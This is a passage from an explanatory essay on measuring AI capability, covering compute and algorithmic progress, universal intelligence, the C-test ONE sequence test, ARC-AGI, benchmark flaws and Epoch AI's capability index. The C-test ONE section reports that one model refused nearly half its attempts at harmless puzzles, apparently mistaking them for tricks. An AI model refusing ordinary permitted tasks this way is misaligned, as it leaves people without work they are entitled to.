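| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 4-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 20-fold |

Compute contributes slightly more than algorithms with the Llama 2 value, but half as much as algorithms with the Llama 3.1 value. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

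The formula can also be written as C = k ln(F × e^(b/k)), where the product in brackets is effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, rounded down from 11.25, the product of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, C rises in a straight line, just as a chess program's Elo rating does when its odds of winning grow by a constant factor each year.

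### What the residual contains

Economists can't observe technological progress directly, so they attribute to it any growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. This remainder is called the Solow residual. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress in AI the same way. Their remainder also includes the effect of any error in the compute figures or the assumed formula.

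Published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls vary widely. In 2024, Anson Ho and co-authors concluded from 231 language models that it halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over five years, a 3-fold annual fall compounds to 243-fold, and a 60-fold annual fall to almost 800 million-fold.

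Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used experiments to look for the sources of this progress, much as hippke did in chess. The 2024 estimate implied that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period, and used estimates from other research for those they could not test. At small scale, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

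Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. The biggest innovation was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to Transformers, the type behind current language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from the switch and about a 3,360-fold gain from all the innovations together. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest models tested had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the result could be sensitive to small errors in the measured slopes.

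If Gundlach and colleagues are right, better algorithms change k as well as b, and the compute saved depends on how much compute a developer has. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but lacked the data to test it. There would also be no single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of Transformers that activate only part of their network at a time, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but is always twice that of ordinary Transformers.

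The growth relative to LSTMs comes entirely from rising compute, so it would stop if compute stopped rising. A forecaster who adds separate contributions from compute and algorithms would therefore underestimate the effect of a slowdown in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a less pessimistic reading. Researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large training runs because compute was growing, and might develop better ones for small runs if compute stopped growing.

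*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, a much larger role than Ho and colleagues give it. It estimates that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithms that all developers share improved efficiency 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute would then contribute about four times as much as shared algorithms. But the paper also finds that developers' private techniques can change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. An outsider who knows only how much compute a company used would miss that difference.

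### Better models from less training compute

Until GPT-5, OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each new whole-numbered GPT model. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Yet Ho and colleagues score GPT-5 at 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of progress.

Epoch AI attributes this to a change in how OpenAI divided its compute. Developers first pre-train a language model on a very large body of data, then refine it in a stage called post-training. Until 2024, they typically used 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. New post-training methods then produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In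 Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, although the compute of the largest training runs grew fivefold a year. The models with the most compute were not always the best. One of Epoch AI's examples is OpenAI's o3, which scores 0.91 units above GPT-4 on the scale of Ho and colleagues. With k = 0.168, tripling the compute adds 0.18 units, so the residual accounts for about four-fifths of the gain. Compute and algorithms did not contribute equally to the performance of the best models of that period.

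Comparing individual models can produce absurd rates of improvement. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues warn that a careless analyst could read this as a fivefold gain in efficiency in a month, which compounds to 5¹², or 244 million-fold, in a year.

It is also unclear which computation F should include. Epoch AI counted only the final training run, but thought that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments were included. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. A developer may also use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and there is no agreed rule on whether the large model's compute counts towards the smaller one's.

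F also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer. The computation recorded for chess is of this kind, because programs use it to choose their moves. A language model can also give better answers if it computes for longer, so its capability is not fixed when training ends. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, at a substantially higher cost per answer. A plot against training compute shows the whole gain as an algorithmic improvement, although part of it comes from the extra computation used to answer.

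Epoch AI expected OpenAI to train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't easily check such forecasts, because companies often disclose little about how they train their models. Even the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 rests on uncertain estimates, and there are no public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. Without a value for F, the formula can't divide those models' progress between compute and algorithms.

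Training compute is most useful as a stand-in for capability when little else changes. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models over eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used them to estimate how benchmark performance rises with pre-training compute, then predicted how far GPT-4.5 should surpass GPT-4 using ten times the compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. A developer can use a curve like this to decide how large a model to train next. Over several years, though, training methods change, so a forecast based on compute must also predict the change in performance that compute doesn't explain. Compute can help to predict capability but can't replace a measure of it, since even the Llama curve depended on benchmark scores.

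## Mathematical definitions of machine intelligence

Benchmark designers usually choose tasks first and then ask what the scores measure. Some theorists instead start with a mathematical definition of intelligence and then look for a test. Such a definition gives every system a value, even if no one can calculate it.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defended defining intelligence before devising tests for it by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so people run a long list of statistical tests instead. But if randomness were defined as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that counted as random. Legg and Hutter concluded that researchers should keep the strong definition and improve the tests.

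### Universal intelligence

From informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, Legg and Hutter distilled the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π).

The agent, π, is anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward, as a game or an exam might. V(μ, π) is the total reward, capped at 1, that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. The sum, Σ, covers every environment a computer could simulate. The result, Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

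K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A short loop can print a trillion zeros, so that string has a low K, but a long random string has a high K because printing it takes a program about as long as the string. In the same theory, the computer scientist Moshe Koppel defined "sophistication" as roughly the length of the part of a shortest description that captures the regularities in a piece of data. It describes structure in data, not the ability of an AI system.

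The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of program length. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the best. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward the use of Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

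A toy version of the sum has three environments and two agents. One agent is a simple learner that tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards, and the other is a chess program. Real environments need much longer programs than these three.

| Environment | K | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for pressing one particular button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
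| Pays for alternating between two buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Pays for winning at chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.1/64 = 0.327. The chess program scores 0.1/4 + 0.1/8 + 1/64 = 0.053, although it plays chess perfectly. Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue below a very basic learning program for the same reason. They did not know where a human would rank, because the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

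Universal intelligence would be awkward to plot even if someone could calculate it. An environment whose program is 20 bits longer than another's gets only about a millionth of the weight, so an AI system could go from useless to perfect at one complicated job with almost no change in its score. The score also can't exceed 1, so its curve must eventually flatten, as benchmark curves do.

### The choice of reference machine

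Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no procedure can find K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce the right output. Each shorter program that researchers find lowers the upper limit on K, but they can't be sure they have reached the minimum.

The other difficulty, which would remain even with unlimited computing power, is that a program's length depends on the computer it is written for. Legg and Hutter used an idealised computer called a universal Turing machine, which can run any program that any other computer can run, but there are infinitely many such machines. Switching from one to another lengthens the shortest programs by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two machines. A few extra bits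 hardly matter when K is in the millions, but K is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so ten extra bits cut a weight to a 1,024th of its value.

Suppose a different machine has chess almost built in, so that the chess environment takes 1 bit to describe and the two button environments take 5 and 6. The learner now scores 0.9/32 + 0.8/64 + 0.1/2 = 0.091, and the chess program scores 0.1/32 + 0.1/64 + 1/2 = 0.505. The chess program now ranks above the learner, although neither agent has changed.

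Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can determine almost all of an agent's score. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that can't be built but gets the highest possible Υ when it uses the same reference machine as the test. They constructed an environment that gives no reward, ever, if an agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and the full reward if it starts with any other. On a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores below 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores above 0.999. They also proved that for any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, there are reference machines that bring its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

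Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could alter the ranking. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple, and they had found the order of their simple example agents fairly stable. The 2015 proofs don't refute this, because they use machines that Leike and Hutter describe as unnatural. But a ranking that depends on choosing a natural machine needs a definition of "natural", and nobody had one. Markus Müller had tried to identify the simplest machines by how easily others could simulate them, but his method has no stable solution. Requiring the machine to have a short translator to some standard machine still leaves someone to choose the standard machine.

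### From a definition to a test

Legg and Hutter suggested approximating Υ by generating random programs, letting the agent act in the environment each one describes, and weighting the rewards by program length. K could be replaced with Kt, devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Kt is computable because, after finding one program that works, a searcher can discard any other that runs too long to have a lower total.

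*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) addresses the problem of building a practical test. Leike and Hutter credit Legg and Veness with choosing weights that are symmetrical between high and low rewards, so that an agent acting at random scores exactly one half. That score provides a reference point but doesn't determine how other agents rank.

An older test, the C-test, uses letter sequences like those in IQ tests instead of interactive environments. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced it in 1998, and Legg and Hutter reproduce some of its questions. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between a series that runs backwards through the alphabet and one that skips every second letter, so the next letter is g.

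These complexities come from the programs that generate the sequences and don't depend on how many people get the answer right. Item response theory, the usual statistical method for such tests, infers a question's difficulty from test-takers' results, so it can't rate a question that nobody has solved. *AI Evaluation* (2014) explains the appeal of defining complexity purely in terms of computation, though the definition still depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

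A C-test question must also have only one reasonable answer. The designers would reject the sequence a, b, b, c, c because two rules of about equal length continue it differently. "The nth letter n times" gives another c, while "one a, then each letter twice" gives d. In 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test. Their main criticism of the C-test was that the test-taker observes but never acts. They also warned that a computer with a few algorithms written for common types of question might get a respectable IQ score but be useless at everything else, which is a danger for any test made only of sequences.

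### A test measured in bits

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) rebuilds the C-test as C-test ONE, for systems that may become more capable than the people who write the questions. The original test's reference machine was a minimal computer with no knowledge of the world. C-test ONE uses a language model instead, so a "program" is an instruction in ordinary English and an item can draw on general knowledge. One item begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N, and its rule is to take the first letter of each chemical element's symbol, in order of atomic number.

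The length of a hint in bits depends on the probability that the reference model gives it. A word with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits, since 2³ = 8. An item's difficulty is the length of the shortest hint that lets the reference model continue the sequence, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model generates while doing so. If that hint is 40 bits long and the model generates 1,024 tokens, the difficulty is 40 + 10 = 50 bits. Sequences that the model can continue without a hint have difficulties of around 10 bits.

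Difficulty in this sense estimates search effort. Trying every possible hint, from the fewest bits up, would take up to about 2⁵⁰ steps to solve a 50-bit item, and each further bit doubles that limit. A small model that has the hint can therefore certify a question that a much stronger model can't answer, because the stronger model has to find the rule.

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote 151 sequences, of which 107 gave consistent results when the model ran their rules repeatedly. Checks with the main reference model, Qwen3-14B, which is small enough to run on a single modest chip, narrowed these to 71 with only one reasonable continuation. Qwen3-14B could solve 51 of those with a hint. Hernández-Orallo then gave the test to twelve language models. Each model was given the start of a sequence and had to produce the next five terms without a mistake. It had three attempts at each sequence, and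 its score was the average.

The table shows five of the twelve models. Its middle columns come from a curve fitted to each model's results on the 51 certified items, and its last column covers all 71 items.

| Model | Success falls to two-thirds at | Success falls to one-third at | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 129 bits | 190 bits | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 119 bits | 182 bits | 57% |
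| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 bits | 171 bits | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69 bits | 105 bits | 32% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8 bits | 10 bits | 9% |

Models solved harder items less often, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success across all the models. They had the most trouble with rules that combined many operations but required little knowledge. The hardest item was rated at 380 bits, so the test extends well beyond the best model's range, though only ten items are above 190 bits. For the ten models that also appear on the ECI, Epoch AI's scale built from many benchmarks, the rank correlation between their abilities on this test and their ECI scores was 0.76.

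The number of characters in a short statement of the rule predicted success almost as well as difficulty measured in bits, with a correlation of −0.70, so the measure may be less special than its theory suggests. Hernández-Orallo found that bits had a clearer advantage on the harder half of the items, where their correlation with success for the six strongest models was −0.48, compared with −0.31 for the length of the rule as first written.

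He defines a model's ability as the difficulty, in bits, at which it succeeds half the time. He claims that this measure not only ranks models well but is also a ratio scale, suitable for measuring the pace of AI progress. The curves put GPT-5.6 Sol at about 160 bits and Claude Haiku 4.5 at about 87, which on a ratio scale would make Sol 1.8 times as capable as Haiku.

To check the claim, Hernández-Orallo repeated the measurement with two other small reference models. If he is right, changing the reference model should multiply every ability by the same factor. Abilities were about 1.46 times as high with the weaker Qwen3-8B as the reference, and the fitted lines passed close to the origin for each pair of reference models. The correlations between the three sets of abilities were at least 0.985. These results are also the best available evidence that reasonable reference machines agree,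 which the 2015 proofs left open. But two of the three models come from the same family, and all three learned from human text.

The check can't detect an arbitrary zero that all three measurements share. The formula measures running time in tokens. Counting arithmetic operations instead, at roughly 28 billion per token for a model the size of Qwen3-14B, would add about 35 bits to every item. The two abilities would become 195 and 122 bits, and their ratio would fall from 1.8 to 1.6. As on an interval scale, the change would preserve differences in bits but not ratios.

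Even the equal steps depend on the choice to plot the logarithm of search effort. The 73 bits between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 correspond to a difference in maximum search effort of a factor of about 10²². Steady growth in bits would mean exponential growth in search effort, just as steady growth in an Elo rating means exponential growth in the odds of winning.

Some of the individual scores are also hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer in 100 of 213 attempts, perhaps because cryptic sequences resemble attempts to trick it and so trigger its safety filters. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version that passes refused requests to another model, and estimates that the other model gave about two-fifths of the replies. He counted remaining refusals and unfinished answers as failures. GPT-5 nano ran out of tokens without answering in 73 of 213 attempts. Gemini 3.6 Flash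 wrote the items and judged the replies as well as taking the test, which could have favoured it. The items are all sequences in English and draw mainly on Western culture, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a model can act in a changing environment.

### Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI

Universal intelligence counts an agent's reward in full, however the agent obtains it. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would be highly intelligent if it succeeded across enough environments. The AI researcher François Chollet disagreed with this approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), arguing that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it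 knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) summarises Chollet's definition of intelligence as the speed of learning divided by the experience and prior knowledge it required. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20,000. They would tie on a benchmark of playing strength, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent. He also gave up on measuring every possible mind on one scale. In his view, intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and general AI should be compared with humans on tasks that require similar starting knowledge.

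*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. The definition is also hard to apply, because it requires measuring prior knowledge and experience in common units before dividing by them. It is hard even to tell which tasks are new to a language model trained on much of the internet.

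Chollet's ARC-AGI tests try to control for knowledge through the choice of tasks. In the early versions, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are easy for people and are meant to resist memorisation and brute-force search. But the score is the share of tasks solved, not the ratio in the definition. Hernández-Orallo objects that the tests don't use the mathematics, since people design most of the items by hand and set their difficulty by human performance. Several versions have saturated and needed replacement, and newer variants are moving towards video games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the tests may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

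## A common scale built from many benchmarks

Like ARC-AGI, Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, a set of research-level mathematics problems, saturated quickly. According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, the best model solved about 5% of the problems in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set in September 2026. The corrections can't explain the rise, because scores climbed just as steeply on the corrected set alone. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives that model, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a score of 5% on the corrected set. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5, both from the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for its own model. Tier 4 therefore covers only about one year of progress, which is too short for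 a researcher who wants to compare several years.

Scores can also stop rising because the test is faulty. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to resolve 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, and automatic tests check each solution. When the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI examined a set of problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, about 3 points above the best model. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

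The tests can also pass inadequate solutions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review solutions that had passed. The maintainers would have rejected many of them, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Epoch AI once called the benchmark's error rate relatively low, but its *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Switching to a newer benchmark doesn't necessarily help. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

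If no single benchmark lasts long enough, researchers can try joining many short-lived ones into one long scale. To do that, they have to work out how hard each benchmark is compared with the others.

### Separating ability from difficulty

Examiners have long had this problem when testing people. A student who gets 80% on an easy exam may know less than one who gets 60% on a hard exam. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains that psychologists developed item response theory to distinguish a person's ability from the difficulty of the test. The theory places people and questions on the same scale. A person's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between their ability and the question's difficulty. The curve that turns this gap into a probability is called the link function.

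A computer can work out how hard each question is without anyone setting the difficulties in advance. Because a question's difficulty depends on how able the people who get it wrong are, and their ability depends on how hard the questions they get right are, the computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best match all the results. Chess officials similarly rate players who have never met by using their games against shared opponents.

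Ho and colleagues applied the idea to AI in the paper behind the ECI, treating a whole benchmark as if it were one question. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ, called the logistic function, is the link function. It rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1, which allows for a benchmark's floor and ceiling. The slope, α, controls how quickly the score rises in between. With α = 1, the formula gives these scores:

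| C − D | Expected score |
|---|---|
| −4 | 2% |
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

This is the same curve as in the Elo system, with the benchmark as the opponent. When α is 1, a gap of one unit corresponds to 174 Elo points.

The slope matters because tasks vary more in difficulty on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to improve by about 13 points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. At the recent rate of progress, about 14 points a year, the best models would take less than a year to cross that range on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

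Two models that have taken different benchmarks can still be compared if a third model has taken both. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the first has a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 27% on the first benchmark, so its capability is −1. Model Y scores 88% on the first, so its capability is 2. Y also scores 27% on the second benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3, one unit above Y's capability. Model Z takes only the second benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 4. Z is five units ahead of X, and the formula predicts that X would score about 2% on the second benchmark.

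In this example the whole comparison depends on Y. If Y happened to be weak in the subject of the second benchmark and scored 12%, that benchmark would appear one unit harder, and Z would appear one unit more capable. A reliable scale needs many models that link each pair of benchmarks, so that one model's peculiarities don't distort the other estimates.

### Fitting the model to 1,324 scores

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. To keep enough overlap, they dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They also left out systems with software built specially for one benchmark, since these could look more capable than they are. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which it runs consistently, and the rest came from outside sources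 whose methods varied.

The formula has 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes to estimate. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The calculation doesn't use models' release dates or the amount of compute developers used, so any trend over time comes from the benchmark scores.

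Even a perfect fit would not determine all 255 numbers. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the gaps between them, so every predicted score stays the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. So the data can't determine where zero lies or how large a unit is. Ho and colleagues fixed both by convention, giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

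An interval scale allows these same freedoms, and Epoch AI uses them to get more convenient numbers in its public index, the ECI. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, compared with 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 ECI points. GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's in the paper but only 19% higher on the ECI, and neither percentage is meaningful. Equal gaps should in theory mean equal improvements, but only if the logistic curve is the right one.

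Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its researchers helped write it, though Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the ECI as an independent product. That page lists 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI now fits the formula with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. It publishes the range that contains the score with 90% probability. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify for the index.

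### Scores and the yearly rate

The table compares the paper's estimates with the public index as Epoch AI had it on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | C in the paper | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 1.40 | 119.5 | 113.4–123.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
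| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.09 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The two sets of scores agree closely. Converted to ECI points, the paper's estimates for all 17 models it lists are within two and a half points of the newer values, despite the new fitting method and additional data. This agreement shows that the scores are fairly stable, but it doesn't show that they are accurate, because both versions use the same formula and many of the same results.

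To measure progress, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of the models that set a new record when they came out. The record rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The ten most capable models were all within about 0.2 units of one another, or four to five months of progress.

The rate hardly depended on any particular benchmark. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time, the median rate was 0.54 and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The rate depended more on the period the data covered. They had mostly used data from 2023 onwards, and adding the sparse results from earlier years lowered the rate to 0.42.

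A rate of 0.55 units a year would be about 13 points a year on the public index. Epoch AI puts the actual rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and at 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024.

Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in the September data, but GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within 1.5 points of it. Each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the order of these four is uncertain. The top score among 240 models is 173 in a more recent version of the index, on Epoch AI's page for Claude Opus 4.5.

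Part of the difference between 162.5 and 173 may come from revisions to the index. The same page gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 152, up from 150 in the September data. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results for some models can shift the scores of others that haven't been retested. Two points are worth almost two months of progress at the current rate, so anyone measuring growth over a few months needs to take both scores from the same version of the index.

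### How well the formula predicts scores

If C summarises a model's performance, it should be enough to predict the model's score on a benchmark, given the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues measured the accuracy of these predictions with R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40.

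They also tested the formula on scores left out of the fit, dividing the data into ten parts and predicting each from the other nine. R² was 0.86, and the typical error was about ten percentage points. That R² is higher partly because it pools all the benchmarks, so it also reflects how well the formula predicts that models score lower on FrontierMath than on an easy quiz. The figures for individual benchmarks are a better guide to how well the formula separates one model from another.

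Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The line fit the scores about equally well, with an R² of 0.87, so this test doesn't favor the S-shaped curve. The choice of shape does affect the distances between models.

Predictions are weakest for the newest benchmarks, which most models fail almost completely. Near the bottom of the curve, a tiny difference in score corresponds to a large difference in capability. With a slope of 1, going from 1% to 2% takes 0.7 units of capability, more than a year of progress, while going from 50% to 51% takes 0.04. So if nearly every model scores 1% or 2% on a benchmark, it could be either slightly or enormously too hard for them. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. In late 2025, their estimates suggested that the hardest tests were still far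 beyond the best models. At roughly that time, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4.

The results might also reflect developers' efforts to do well on famous benchmarks. To check, Ho and colleagues compared nine benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published a score with ten on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few benchmarks the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind closed ones.

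### What the scores leave out

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 3 on their scale has no plain meaning. One of their suggestions is to compare scores with those of familiar models. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.05 units, so o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a step above GPT-4. But this gives little idea of what a system two steps above GPT-5 could do. They also translate scores into time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models can complete. Each gain of about 0.19 units goes with a doubling in task length (R² = 0.85), but they call this translation fairly speculative.

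People's impressions of AI models don't always match the scores. Many users thought that GPT-5 was a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. But in the version of the fit that includes older models, GPT-5 scored about 1 unit higher than GPT-4, while GPT-4 scored about 0.6 units higher than GPT-3. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less striking, or that the early scores are unreliable because there is so little data. Equal differences in C may also not be equally noticeable to users. The scores also ignore speed and price.

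The index can't be better than the tests that go into it. Benchmarks rarely resemble real work, and Ho and colleagues think their selection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A model that is excellent at one specialised job can get a low ECI score. Faulty benchmarks also distort the fit, because under the formula a sufficiently capable model would score 100%. If broken tests keep every model below 84% on SWE-bench Verified, a model that solves every solvable problem looks no better than one with a predicted score of 84%.

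Test conditions add more noise. The Decoder reports an Epoch AI comparison in which the same model scored between 74% and 80% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, depending on the settings. Scores varied more on SWE-bench Verified, where a model uses tools through separate software. When Ho and colleagues had several results for one model on the same benchmark, they kept the highest, which favours models tested more often.

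Using whole benchmarks instead of single questions causes another problem. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, but it enters the fit as one average, with no more weight than a much smaller test. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering both would roughly double its weight, even though no model's answers had changed.

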